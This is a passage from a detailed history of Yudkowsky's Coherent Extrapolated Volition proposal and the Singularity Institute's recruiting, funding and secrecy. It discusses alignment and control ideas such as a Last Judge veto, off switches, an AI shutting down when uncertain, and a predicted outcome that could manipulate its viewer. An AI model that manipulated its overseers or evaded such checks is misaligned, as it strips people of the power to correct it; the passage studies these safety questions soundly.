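2. "Thought faster": a person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought, and prefer it.
3. "Were more the people we wished we were": Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others. In fact he hates Steve, although he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, the murder is not part of his volition.
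4. "Had grown up farther together": people change by living with others, so the AI does not model each of them as if they had done all their thinking in a padded cell.
5. "Where the extrapolation converges": if the future depends on choices that humanity has not yet made and the AI cannot predict, the AI leaves the options open.
6. "Where our wishes cohere": the AI acts on what people agree about, and takes account of how strongly they feel.
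7. "Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": the AI asks whether Fred wants a particular desire to count before it asks what follows from that desire.
8. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the procedure can rewrite or replace itself if people would want it to.

Philosophers had discussed similar ideas for decades. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) placed CEV among "ideal preference" theories, which define what is good for people by what they would want under ideal conditions. Richard Brandt had defended one such theory in 1979. These theories use second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, as when someone wants to eat cake but wishes she did not want to. Yudkowsky applied the idea to all of humanity at once and proposed that a machine should act on what humanity would want under such conditions.

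### How far to trust an extrapolation

Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how reliable an extrapolated wish is, which he expected to replace with something more elegant. Spread is unpredictability. For example, the AI might be able to predict only a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would not want the banana if you got it but would complain if you didn't. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to you as you are now. You would readily agree with a short-distance wish. A medium-distance wish would seem obvious only after long education and argument, and a long-distance wish would be incomprehensible to you.

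Yudkowsky thought that people should hardly ever go beyond short-distance extrapolation when they help their friends, because they predict badly and are too fond of running other people's lives. The AI could go further, but it would need more agreement to steer humanity towards a particular future than to rule one out. In his example, there is an 80% chance that our unimaginably distant selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody today could follow. He did not think this would justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but he thought it probably would justify stopping anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes.

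Agreement was also more than a count of heads. In the paper's example, a weak and muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10%. Yudkowsky gave no figures for strength, so the ones used here are invented for illustration. If the majority's preference has a strength of 0.1 and the minority's has a strength of 0.9, the totals are

0.60 × 0.1 = 0.06 and 0.10 × 0.9 = 0.09.

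The minority wins, and would still win with any share of the population above 6.7%. If the majority felt twice as strongly, it would lead by 0.12 to 0.09. That lead might still be too narrow for the AI to carry out the majority's plan, but the same lead might be enough for a minority to block it.

The sum assumes that the AI can measure one person's strength of feeling on the same scale as another's. Economists have long disputed whether anyone can. Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Muehlhauser and Helm replied that this is a severe problem only if preferences are mere rankings, and that neuroscientists had found that the brain also encodes their strength. Their reply answers Arrow but does not supply a common scale, because the strength of a signal in Fred's brain does not determine how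 much it should count against one in Steve's.

If there was too much spread and muddle, a young AI was supposed to leave the question open rather than guess, and to call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down.

### The initial dynamic

Yudkowsky called CEV an initial dynamic, the first procedure the programmers give the AI for working out what humanity wants. Its main task would be to find a better procedure. He hoped to tell the AI to write "a piece of code that humanity wants to run", which he said might be a legislature, a constitution or something other than a Friendly AI. The programmers would therefore not need to get everything right, as long as their first version was good enough to recognise improvements, which is much the same condition a seed AI has to meet.

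Yudkowsky imagined that under CEV the AI might set a few background rules, as dependable as laws of nature and simple enough for people to learn, and otherwise leave people alone. But he wanted to keep these ideas out of the initial dynamic because they were guesses, and a guess built into the first version could be hard to remove.

Two days after writing the paper, he noticed that he had broken this rule by putting the balance between agreement and influence, which was a guess about how a good society should work, into the initial dynamic. If every change required a compromise, people would have to compromise even on how to stop compromising, and the programmers' first attempt might last forever. He decided that a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the procedure completely. He declared the essay obsolete but left the old text in to show that he was still working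 on the problem, and added that he might scrap CEV entirely in 2005.

The change made it easier to correct the programmers' mistakes but weakened the protection for minorities. Under the old rule, a determined 10% could block a half-hearted 60%. A majority strong enough to rewrite the procedure could abolish that rule along with everything else.

### Removing the reason to fight

A race to build the first superintelligence is more dangerous if each side expects the winner to impose its own values. Yudkowsky wanted a goal that rivals could accept whoever finished first. He imagined a man called Dennis, who thinks it is only fair that he own the world. Nobody else would advise the programmers to listen to Dennis. Other people might each prefer to own the world themselves, but Yudkowsky would delete the adviser's name from any advice before reading it, so the advice would have to be a general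 principle.

Yudkowsky tested this idea with a thought experiment in which al-Qaeda has programmers skilled enough to build a Friendly AI and humble enough to fear that they might ruin the future of Islam by mistake. They ask themselves what they would tell an atheist American Jew who was building a superintelligence. He would ignore an order to obey the Qur'an, so they look for advice that would lead even him out of what they see as his errors. They decide to tell him to extrapolate what he and everyone else in the world would want if they knew more, which is the same advice he would give them.

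*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) describes this as a story in which the fundamentalists and the atheist discover that they share a single extrapolated volition. But in Yudkowsky's version they agree only on the procedure. The terrorists still expect it to lead everyone to Islam, and he doubts that. Yudkowsky later made the same point in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* with two physicists whose estimates of the electron's mass differ by a factor of a million. Neither wants to program an AI with the other's figure, and a figure in between would satisfy neither, but both can accept an AI that works out the mass from the evidence. He admitted that agreeing to this is easier before anyone has seen the answer.

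The physicists' agreement is also more secure than the terrorists', because the electron's mass does not depend on what anyone thinks of it. Terrorists who suspected, even before anyone ran the extrapolation, that it would make Muslims less devout would have a reason to reject it. CEV would therefore remove the motive to fight only for people who were unsure of their own values or confident that reflection would vindicate them. Yudkowsky claimed no more than this, and wrote that he did not know whether two equally careful projects would have anything left to fight over.

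Yudkowsky argued that the programmers deserved no larger vote than anyone else. He admitted that their choice of a starting procedure might shape the whole future, but said that a bird singing outside their window might do so too. He thought they could at least avoid using their position to favour themselves.

### The Last Judge and the off switch

The programmers could act honestly and still get a terrible result, so somebody might have to check what the AI was about to do. Yudkowsky suggested a Last Judge, a person chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve or reject it. He had not decided whether the plan needed one, and he expected the theory of Friendly AI to settle what kind of check was necessary.

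Yudkowsky hesitated to have a judge review the predicted outcome because even a good future would contain something that horrified the judge. Many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, and some abolitionists might have had second thoughts about ending slavery if they had seen that it led to interracial marriage. He later gave the example of ancient Greeks who built a CEV. If they had looked at the result, they might have rejected it because it lacked glorious deaths in battle. If they had refused on principle to look, a programming error might have turned their world into paperclips. Looking could also be dangerous if the prediction contained something able to manipulate a human mind.

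Yudkowsky allowed the judge only a yes-or-no answer to limit the judge's power, and he applied the same principle to the programmers. They could stop the project at any point before they set the AI irrevocably in motion, but they could not adjust the result to their liking. "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not," he wrote. He would allow them perhaps three attempts at a starting procedure. Choosing among three results would give them log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Choosing among sixteen would give them four bits, and he thought a team that needed so many attempts was incompetent.

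A Last Judge could probably recognise a solar system full of paperclips. A subtler failure would be much harder to spot, because one person can examine only a tiny part of a predicted civilisation and may not understand why it is the way it is. The judge is a reasonable last precaution, but a weak substitute for knowing that the procedure works.

### What if people's volitions never agree?

Yudkowsky expected some agreement, partly because many quarrels depend on mistakes of fact or poor reasoning, which extrapolation would correct. He also expected hostile motives to cancel out and goodwill to add up, since Catholics and Protestants in Belfast hate each other but someone like Gandhi loves everyone. In Muehlhauser and Helm's example, Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, but their desires might become more similar if both learned that neither Jesus nor Allah exists.

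This example assumes that both religions are false, which shows how much the forecast of agreement can depend on the forecaster's own opinions. It is also unclear how far agreement about facts would produce agreement about values. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), a decision theory paper, supports a modest version of the hope for agreement. It treats people's values as provisional and finds that reflecting on them can avert or reduce apparent conflicts. But the result assumes that reflection takes almost no time or other resources, and reflection may reduce a conflict without ending it.

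If no agreement emerged, the AI was not supposed to invent one. Yudkowsky accepted that "humanity wants nothing in particular" was a possible answer. He later distinguished partial from total disagreement. If people agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should protect them from becoming paperclips and not interfere with their choice of toppings. If they seem to agree on nothing at all, the programmers have probably chosen a silly definition of what people want and should think again.

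The reply about pizza is a good one, but the other reply makes the theory hard to refute, because its author can blame the definition for any failure to find agreement. Yudkowsky warned that after a dozen attempts, the version that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

The programmers would also have to decide how much agreement the AI needs before it acts. If it needs nearly everyone's agreement, it may do very little, and a small group could prevent it from curing ageing. If it needs much less, a majority may use it against the rest. The AI cannot get the first threshold from humanity's extrapolated wishes, because it needs a threshold to determine what those wishes are.

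### Cruel majorities and destructive minorities

Yudkowsky called it "a real possibility" that most people would remain selfish even after extrapolation. If only 20% cared about fairness, the other 80% might vote to let anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them, since the voters themselves would not be harmed.

A correspondent asked why Yudkowsky did not simply rule such things out. He answered that an AI could learn about inalienable rights only from people who believed in them, and that writing his own list into the AI would amount to taking over the world. If he listed ten rights, he expected to get at least three wrong. He guessed that humanity would choose a bill of rights for itself in the next version, but if it didn't, the Last Judge could still refuse.

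In his later account, he proposed a more elaborate check:

1. The AI works out the extrapolated volition of everyone on Earth.
2. It does the same for the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contribution, and lets this group's volition accept or reject the first result without changing it.
3. After a rejection, the AI repeats the first step but leaves out the parts of people's extrapolated reasoning that would ignore everyone else if they had unchecked power. The contributors' volition then votes again.
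4. After a second rejection, the AI shuts down safely.

Somebody who would have ignored everyone else's wishes has little reason to object to the third step. But the second step gives the project's staff and donors a veto, with the largest share going to those who gave most. In 2004 Yudkowsky had insisted that the builders should have no larger vote than anyone else. A veto is less than full control, but he now thought that treating everyone equally could be dangerous enough to justify an exception.

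A small minority could be dangerous too. Nick Bostrom had suggested settling disagreements between moral theories with an imaginary parliament, in which each theory's delegates bargain over decisions. Yudkowsky liked this model because a few people who cared strongly about animals could outweigh a majority that cared little. In Bostrom's version, if the bargaining fails, one delegate chosen at random becomes dictator. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of CEV, pointed out what this would mean if 1% of people sincerely wanted to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose that a good future is worth +1, an empty one 0 and hell −100, and that any of the other 99% would create the good future. The expected value of a random dictator is then

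0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is worse than nothing for the 99%, so they would do better to give the 1% all the world's resources in return for a promise not to build the hell. In 2023 Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not reliably intelligent enough to implement CEV. A better rule for what happens when bargaining fails might remove the flaw, but it shows that an apparently fair detail of the procedure could decide the whole outcome.

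### Simulated people and missing voters

To predict what billions of people would want after years of reflection, the AI might have to model them in such detail that the models became conscious. It could then create and harm vast numbers of people while working out what to do. When asked about this, Yudkowsky replied that people imagine one another all the time without creating anyone, and that the AI would need only approximate answers, such as 99% confidence that between 78% and 82% of people would support some proposal. He worried more that a ban on conscious simulations would bias the result, perhaps even on the question of which simulations count as conscious. He told the questioner to ask again in a year. Eight years later, Muehlhauser and Helm still listed it as an open question whether anyone could run the process without unacceptable harm.

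Someone must also decide whose minds the AI reads, and Yudkowsky chose all living humans. He would not include animals at the start, because their extrapolated wishes might be very strange and because humans who cared about animals could have them included later. He also argued on political grounds that including all living humans is an obvious choice for rivals to agree on, since the living, unlike the dead, can object to the project.

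That reason does not cover infants or uncontacted tribes, who cannot object either. Yudkowsky included them partly because they will live in the future that the AI creates, and partly because leaving them out seemed like something a jerk would do. Many animals will live in that future too, so for them the argument depends on trusting humans to speak on their behalf.

Another possibility was to give each person their own extrapolated wish, without any collective decision. Yudkowsky rejected this as a starting point because a collective procedure could later switch to an individual one, but an individual procedure could never change the rules that govern everybody. He also feared that an AI that extrapolated only a six-month-old's own mind might turn the baby into something else entirely, since a baby that age has no wish to become an adult human.

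### Wei Dai's objection to untested metaethics

Metaethics is the study of what moral values are, including whether moral truths exist independently of what anyone thinks. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, Wei Dai criticized MIRI for "rolling their own metaethics", which he thought unwise even if the technical problems were manageable. The phrase adapts a rule among programmers against inventing their own encryption. In *Please, Don’t Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025), he recalled quickly breaking a confident colleague's random-number generator as an intern in a software company's cryptography department. Cryptographers learn to distrust their own ideas from such experiences, which philosophers seldom have because hardly anyone can refute a philosophical theory so decisively.

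Wei Dai objected to building something of great consequence that depends on a new theory, though not to new theories themselves. An AI that follows human values may miss objective moral truths if they exist, while an AI told to look for them could be disastrous if they don't. If moral statements express attitudes that cannot be mistaken, there may be no moral errors for the AI to help people correct. He suggested designing AI so that the outcome would be acceptable under every plausible theory.

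CEV partly meets this standard. Yudkowsky argued in 2004 that if some moral argument would convince every open-minded person, it would convince the extrapolated people too. CEV would therefore discover an objective morality only if humans could come to accept it. If people cannot be mistaken about their values, CEV might override wishes that needed no correction. Yudkowsky also wrote in 2004 that a CEV would have no moral authority and was just his attempt not to be a jerk. He later identified "right" with what a person's extrapolated volition would endorse, and claimed that only this view answered all the standard questions of metaethics consistently. Wei Dai's charge applies more strongly to that later claim than to the original proposal.

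One commenter asked Wei Dai what anyone could do except devise their own metaethics, since philosophy has no tested standard theory. Another argued that any other project that built a superintelligence would do the same, or would not think about metaethics at all. These replies show that the Institute was no worse than its likely rivals in this respect, but they do not make the plan safe. If nobody can solve the problem or design around it, Wei Dai would prefer to say so openly and support a pause in AI development.

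### How others developed the idea, and what replaced it

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, Tarleton (2010) presented CEV to researchers who wanted to give machines moral rules. He argued that they should build a system that finds out what goals people would, on reflection, want it to have, rather than program in one moral theory. He also identified the parts of the proposal that were still too vague.

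Muehlhauser and Helm hoped that extrapolated values would be simpler and more consistent than present ones, and so easier to give to a machine. They proposed starting with neuroscience. The brain has a habit system, which repeats whatever worked before, and a planning system, which compares possible results. People's choices may look inconsistent because habits interfere with plans. If so, researchers might be able to recover a consistent set of values from the planning system alone. Muehlhauser and Helm called this only a preliminary step. It would give researchers one person's present values, which they would still have to extrapolate and combine with everyone else's. It also assumes that people would side with their planning system on reflection.

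Bostrom brought CEV to a much wider audience in *Superintelligence* (2014). He treated it as an example of indirect normativity, in which the designers specify a way of finding the goal rather than the goal itself. He also considered telling the AI to do whatever is morally right, or to follow humanity's CEV except where that would be morally impermissible. The second option could stop a cruel majority, but only if there are moral truths and the AI can discover them, so it depends even more on metaethics than CEV does.

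Yudkowsky later reserved CEV for an AI that its builders were "extremely confident" they could align with a complicated goal. Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell had objected in 2012 that any AI of this kind would be dangerous, and MIRI later turned from a Sovereign AI, which pursues a broad goal on its own judgement, to a Task AI limited to particular jobs. Yudkowsky then thought CEV might suit a project's second AI. He considered even phrases like "know more" too complicated to program directly. The AI would first have to learn what people mean by their instructions, and somebody could then instruct it to carry out CEV.

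Recent critics question the goal more than the engineering. *Societal and technological progress* (2025) objects to treating human disagreement as a mistake that hides a single true set of values. This is not quite fair to the 2004 paper, in which Yudkowsky wrote that he thought a single grand moral theory was unlikely. But CEV does rank what idealised people would agree on above the arrangements that real people make, such as a peace agreement that Catholics and Protestants in Belfast can keep without ever wanting the same things. *Positive Alignment* (2026) names CEV as a forerunner but does not assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. It aims for many people and organisations to use AI for different purposes.

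Kazeev and Phan (2026) think in *Position* that CEV relies too much on what humans want. They would train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to people's differing values only inside those limits. Yudkowsky had warned against fixed principles because the people choosing them might choose badly and leave no way to correct the mistake. Kazeev and Phan defend their limits as what people want from AI when they reflect on it. This is in effect a small extrapolation on humanity's behalf, which CEV was supposed to prevent builders from making. The advantage of their approach is that developers can already test a system's accuracy with forecasting scores, while nobody can yet calculate the extrapolated volition of even one person.

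## Recruiting a small team through a community about rationality

The Institute needed people to work out the theory of a stable goal and then write the seed AI. Emerson (2004) reported in *The SIAI Voice*, the Institute's first bulletin, that the development team had only two confirmed members in May 2004, including Yudkowsky. Emerson called the search for others a top priority.

### Why so few people

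Yudkowsky had once wanted a large team. In March 1999, *NOW* (Yudkowsky, 1999) proposed a foundation with a few million dollars in seed money that would finish his design and recruit a "Manhattan-Project-like number of programmers" through a website.

By July 2001, Yudkowsky thought that a crowd of volunteers could not build an AI. He pointed out that open-source projects work best when the programmers already understand what they are making, and that Linux was not the first system of its kind. Volunteers also want to see a program do something interesting, but an AI might need a great deal of code before it could do anything at all. He thought the project would need "a very tightly knit team", at least in the early stages. He allowed that a part-time volunteer could take on a piece with clear boundaries, but expected all other work to require creativity and deep understanding from everyone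 involved.

Michael Wilson, the Institute's second researcher, held a similar view in 2005. He argued on a mailing list called "seedaiwannabees" that a single theorist could solve the problem by drawing on earlier work, and he doubted that a large team of programmers would add much.

These arguments are stronger against loosely organised volunteers than against a large company, whose employees can also work closely together. The Institute could not have paid a large staff anyway.

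### What a seed AI programmer needed

Yudkowsky set out the requirements in "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", a page on the SL4 list's wiki. Emerson's bulletin referred applicants to that page, and the job description that the Institute published on 1 June 2004 was probably a version of it. Yudkowsky warned at length that even the best programmers in the world might not be good enough. People who were not geniuses could donate money or compete for a few places as ordinary programmers. The bulletin asked for Singularitarians who knew software engineering and cognitive science, so applicants had to share the Institute's purpose already.

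Yudkowsky thought nobody yet had the skills he needed, so he couldn't advertise for them. He looked for signs of talent and quick learning, such as success at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. In December 2009 someone asked why he didn't recruit from Google, Intel or DARPA, the American military's research agency. He answered, "Not nearly high-end enough." A former contestant in the programming olympiad disagreed, saying he had met equally brilliant people at Google and had learned from his doctoral work that solving small problems quickly is different from predicting which line of research will succeed.

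Yudkowsky thought that building an AGI required clear thinking as well as talent. In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he considered an AGI researcher who was also a creationist, and concluded that nobody could understand thinking well enough to build an AGI and still be a creationist. He hoped that people could learn to think clearly.

According to Timelines, he had written in an April 2003 update to the SL4 list that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers by writing a book on the theory and practice of rationality. In 2011 he explained that, after several years of failing to get other people involved, he had decided to go back and teach the basics. These included scope insensitivity, the tendency to care barely more about a million victims than about a thousand. He thought that people who did not know about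 such errors would always prefer a more appealing charity to AI research.

### The Sequences and LessWrong

The book began as essays on Overcoming Bias, a blog that Robin Hanson started in November 2006. Yudkowsky published a long series there, known as the Sequences, and finished it in April 2009. The essays cover probability, common errors of reasoning, evolution, morality and AI, and they include the 2008 essays about his change of mind. The later collected edition, *Rationality*, describes them as the source of formative ideas behind LessWrong, MIRI and much of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most useful ways to do good.

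In February 2009 Yudkowsky started LessWrong, using his essays as its first material. Readers could now publish their own posts. The Institute called the site a key venue for recruitment, and Yudkowsky said it was probably the nearest thing to a job advertisement for the skills he wanted. He also thought that an intelligent person who read it from start to finish would be able to dismiss the existing AGI projects. The essays taught general reasoning as well as his view of AI.

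Writing about rationality took up much of Yudkowsky's time for more than two years, while the Institute still lacked the theory it needed. In December 2009, a critic asked why he was spending his time on blogging and a book about rationality if he wanted to build Friendly AI before anyone else. Yudkowsky replied that he had done some work on decision theory that summer, but that the book mattered more to him than writing up his earlier results for publication. Another reader suggested that good technical papers would be more reliable than a book on rationality for attracting the one person in a million he was looking for.

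That reader was probably right about mathematicians. Several came to the workshops of 2012 and 2013, where the Institute offered them specific problems to solve. Blogging may still have been the better way to find donors and organisers. Yudkowsky said in 2011 that the Institute had grown faster and attracted more interesting people since he began explaining the basics.

### Interns and Visiting Fellows

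The Institute began taking summer interns in 2008. The next summer, 15 LessWrong readers shared a big house in Santa Clara, California. At the end of 2009, the Institute replaced the summer program with Visiting Fellowships that people could start at any time. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, Salamon (2009) asked for capable people who aspired to rationality and cared passionately about reducing existential risk. She welcomed "dazzling brilliance at math or philosophy", but also experience in management, law or web design. Fellows received room, board and, if necessary, airfare, but no pay.

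They were there to work on projects other than writing an AI. Salamon's list included decision theory and other "non-dangerous" foundations of AI, papers on AI risk for academic journals, posts for LessWrong, and The Uncertain Future, a website that helped people turn their guesses about technology into a consistent forecast.

Salamon also had to undo some of the discouragement caused by the programmer requirements. She wrote that more than one brilliant person had not contacted the Institute because they feared they weren't good enough, and several readers replied that Yudkowsky's page had discouraged them. One said it smacked of "only the cool kids can play with us". Yudkowsky answered that the requirements applied only to the team that would build the AI. He added that Salamon and Michael Vassar, the Institute's president since early 2009, could cooperate with a much wider range of people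 than he could.

Some of those who came stayed involved. A Swedish software developer spent five weeks at the house in 2009, working on a conference website, on The Uncertain Future, and on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton. The developer returned that autumn to look for a programming job nearby, partly to earn money to donate. Another intern from that summer came back as a volunteer to write academic papers. Amy Willey Labenz arrived as an intern in September 2009, uncovered a theft of the Institute's money in November, and was chief operating officer by April 2010. Luke Muehlhauser became an intern in April 2011 and executive director that November. Muehlhauser (2011) recalled in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* that one of his first projects was helping to write the Institute's first strategic plan, on which he spent more than a hundred hours.

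These people were valuable to a small charity, but few of them resembled the programmers Yudkowsky had described. Marcello Herreshoff came closer. He had trained for mathematics competitions and worked with Yudkowsky in the summers while he was a student at Stanford. Herreshoff once proved in thirty seconds a result that Yudkowsky had failed to prove in an hour.

The institute did not find everyone through the blogs, either. Shulman had taken part in one of Yudkowsky's AI-box experiments in August 2005, more than a year before Overcoming Bias existed.

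### Harry Potter and the Center for Applied Rationality

From February 2010 to March 2015, Yudkowsky serialised *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* online. In the novel, Harry approaches magic as a scientist would. It reached people who might never have read a blog about probability, and some of them gave money. MIRI later asked nearly everyone who had donated more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first come across the institute, and four named the novel. The survey covered only donors, so it does not show how many researchers the book brought in.

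In 2012 the Institute began turning its rationality training into a separate organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), so that it could concentrate on AI safety itself. That June, Muehlhauser (2012), in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, explained how training might produce the researchers whom the Institute had failed to find. He wanted people with the ability of olympiad medal winners who were also altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working, unusually rational and so committed to reducing AI risk that Google or a hedge fund could not hire them away. He thought that the number of such people on Earth might be close to zero, so the Institute would have to create them:

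1. Find people with enough mathematical ability, which he thought was the hardest quality to teach.
2. Train them in rationality and the risks of AI.
3. Concentrate on the few who become deeply committed to both.
4. Choose the most altruistic, trustworthy and determined of these.
5. Try them out for three months and keep the best.

One reader estimated that fewer than 500 candidates a year would qualify by winning an olympiad medal. If, for illustration, one in ten of them became committed and one in ten of those met the other requirements, there would be about five people a year, enough for a small team if most of them accepted. Muehlhauser did not require a medal, so the pool of candidates was larger.

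Time was a greater difficulty, because high-school students and undergraduates would need five to ten more years of study before they could do basic research, as another reader pointed out. On the companion post, *Reaching young math/compsci talent*, a commenter warned against ignoring older mathematicians and asked whether the Institute would turn away the celebrated physicist Edward Witten, then 60. Muehlhauser's plan made sense for building a research field over decades, but less sense for a team that had to finish before careless competitors did, unless those competitors were also decades away.

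### The donors

At first the Institute depended on one couple. Brian and Sabine Atkins paid Yudkowsky $24,000 a year and gave him a place to live rent-free, until their finances forced them to stop in November 2002. Another donor covered the next four months. In *Finding new support for SIAI Research Fellowship*, Yudkowsky (2002) estimated that replacing the whole arrangement would cost $32,000 a year. He expected little from large foundations because he thought their committee members were afraid of looking foolish to one another. He hoped instead for support from individuals who could decide quickly.

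In 2004 the Institute was still asking for $10,000 in matching funds towards a "subsistence salary" for him. That spring, its five regular donors gave a total of $280 a month. The largest single gift in March and April was $7,000 from Edwin Evans.

The Institute's funding grew when Peter Thiel, the co-founder of PayPal, matched $100,000 in donations between December 2005 and February 2006. He also joined its board of advisors and remained an important donor, later through his foundation, until 2015. Emerson told Fight Aging!, a blog about extending human life, that Thiel had become involved partly because he was impressed by Yudkowsky's work.

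Thiel also supported the first Singularity Summit, a public conference held at Stanford on 13 May 2006. Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program organised it, and the Institute co-sponsored it. A month beforehand, Yudkowsky (2006) told the SL4 list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13* that seats were going fast. The Summit became an annual event, and the Institute came to run it. Yudkowsky later said that well-known supporters such as Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil were the only thing that had seemed to raise the Institute's credibility.

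In December 2010 Evans, the donor from 2004, and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, offered to match up to $125,000 in donations. This was slightly more than the $118,803 that the Institute had reported stolen in 2009. Two former employees had taken the money, and by mid-2012 the Institute had recovered only several thousand dollars.

By February 2011 the Institute was spending about $500,000 a year, according to notes published by GiveWell (2011). Four full-time employees earned about $226,000 between them, including $80,000 for Yudkowsky, and the fellows cost about $15,000 a month. The Summit made a small profit, and at the end of 2012 the Institute sold it to Singularity University, a separate organisation that teaches about new technologies.

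### A community instead of a programming team

The Institute did not build a development team with the money. Its four employees in 2011 were Yudkowsky, Salamon, Vassar and Willey Labenz. Vassar and Willey Labenz ran the organisation, so the Institute had at most two paid full-time researchers, no more than in 2005.

The Institute did get more papers. Shulman and Tarleton wrote about AI risk and CEV in 2010, Muehlhauser did so in 2012, and Herreshoff worked with Yudkowsky on self-modifying agents. Google Scholar found 29 works that mentioned MIRI by its new name in 2013 and 138 in 2020. These counts show growing attention, but much of it may have come from the general rise of interest in AI. Paul Christiano, an olympiad silver medallist who was a research associate at the Institute by 2012, later led work on AI alignment at OpenAI, but the Institute's recruiting may not have been responsible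 for his career.

The Institute partly intended to create the community. From 2007 its tax forms listed fostering a research community as one of its purposes, along with developing the AI. Muehlhauser wrote in 2012 that it was not obvious the Institute should ever host a Friendly AI team, but that working towards one would be useful anyway, because it would strengthen the organisation and bring able people to the cause. He had a point, but almost any growth would count as success by that standard. The recruiting had failed in its original aim of assembling people to write a seed AI. By October 2013 Yudkowsky no longer insisted that MIRI build the AI, and said in Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) that the eventual project only had to be careful enough from the start.

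### Did the recruiting select for agreement?

A recruit who had read the Sequences, moved into the Institute's house and become deeply committed to its cause was likely to agree with Yudkowsky about many things. In a comment on Muehlhauser's plan, Wei Dai warned that the team seemed likely to have one philosophical thinker of Yudkowsky's kind and a number of mathematicians, and asked who would catch the philosopher's mistakes. He wrote that being unable to find a second such thinker would be reason enough not to build the team. He also questioned the demand for deep commitment, because he thought a highly rational person would be quite uncertain whether AI risk was the best thing to work on and would be ready to change direction.

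Outsiders had related worries. The mathematician who interviewed Yudkowsky in 2011 wrote that groups with different visions of the future did most of their serious thinking among themselves and became more confident than an outsider would find reasonable. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky doubted that the institute's members were as unusually rational as they believed.

LessWrong's treatment of critics gives some support to both sides. The man who complained in 2009 that Yudkowsky had published no mathematics and had no working program was rude and called LessWrong's readers a cult. One of them remarked that seeing the group punish a lone dissenter had a good influence on everyone else. But others on the site agreed with his complaint about the lack of publications, and politer critics were received much better. Karnofsky's post explaining why GiveWell did not recommend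 the Institute was for years the most popular on LessWrong. Muehlhauser thanked Wei Dai for his comment and said he was writing a follow-up that would take it into account.

The Institute also tried to recruit people who thought differently. Salamon's call listed "cognitive diversity" as an advantage, meaning any difference from the typical LessWrong reader that might help someone notice what others had missed. The Swedish developer reported that fellows did not have to share the Institute's beliefs and that people in the house discussed disagreements thoroughly.

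The community was therefore more open to criticism than its harshest critics allowed. But publishing a critic's argument does not put the critic on the team. Any project of this kind has to choose people who take the danger seriously, since a careless member could ruin it. The Institute went further by drawing most of its recruits from readers who had learned from the same author why AI was dangerous, how a mind works and what counts as good reasoning. If he was wrong about one of these, his recruits were likely to share the mistake. That risk would have been greatest in a small team working in secret, because outsiders could not check its reasoning.

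## Secrecy about how to build AGI

In 2001 the Singularity Institute put its designs for a seed AI and a Friendly goal system online, and Yudkowsky wanted the theory of Friendliness to spread as widely as possible. Ten years later he still wrote freely about rationality and the dangers of AI, but he was reluctant to release work that he thought would help anyone build an AGI.

### From open designs to withheld ideas

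The Institute kept its code private before it kept any ideas secret. In July 2001, Yudkowsky gave engineering reasons for withholding the code rather than citing danger. Anyone could still read and borrow from the design he set out that year in *Creating Friendly AI*.

By 2009 Yudkowsky's attitude had changed. That year, in *Let's reimplement EURISKO!*, a programmer proposed that LessWrong's readers write an open-source version of Eurisko, Lenat's self-modifying program from the early 1980s. Lenat had never released the code, and the programmer knew of nobody who had confirmed his results. Yudkowsky answered, "I'm glad the source code isn't published." He thought this approach led only to AGI, not to Friendly AI, and that rebuilding the program would not help humanity. A reader asked whether he believed that so little separated an interesting AI from a disastrous one. He replied that any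 self-modifying program even slightly better than all earlier ones had a noticeable chance of going badly wrong, and that he did not know how many such improvements it would take.

In the discussion, Yudkowsky brought up a dispute from the early work on nuclear reactors. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted to hide a measurement showing that purified graphite would work in a reactor, and his colleague Enrico Fermi wanted to publish it. They kept it secret. Germany relied on heavy water instead and, by Yudkowsky's account, gave up its bomb project when the Allies destroyed the supply. Yudkowsky hoped that he would have hidden the measurement too. He said that before 2001 he would probably have sided with Fermi, because deep down he still believed that no real harm could come to someone who was honestly doing science.

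The graphite secret was easier to keep than a theory of intelligence would have been, because it was a single measurement and had to stay hidden only until the end of the war. The Institute would have had to keep its ideas from every careless AI project until it finished a Friendly AI, and any of those projects might have come up with the same ideas independently.

### Why publish safety ideas but not capability ideas?

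Ideas about how to build AGI help everyone who is trying to build one, including people who take no precautions, while ideas about how to make AGI safe help only those who want to use them. The clearest later statement of this asymmetry is *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), an essay by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex. In his story, the careful Dr. Good discovers the principles of AI and puts off building a superintelligence until his team has done the safety work. But the team posts its findings online, where Dr. Amoral downloads them and starts the machine at once. Alexander wrote that openness risks "letting the most careless person in the world determine the speed of AI research".

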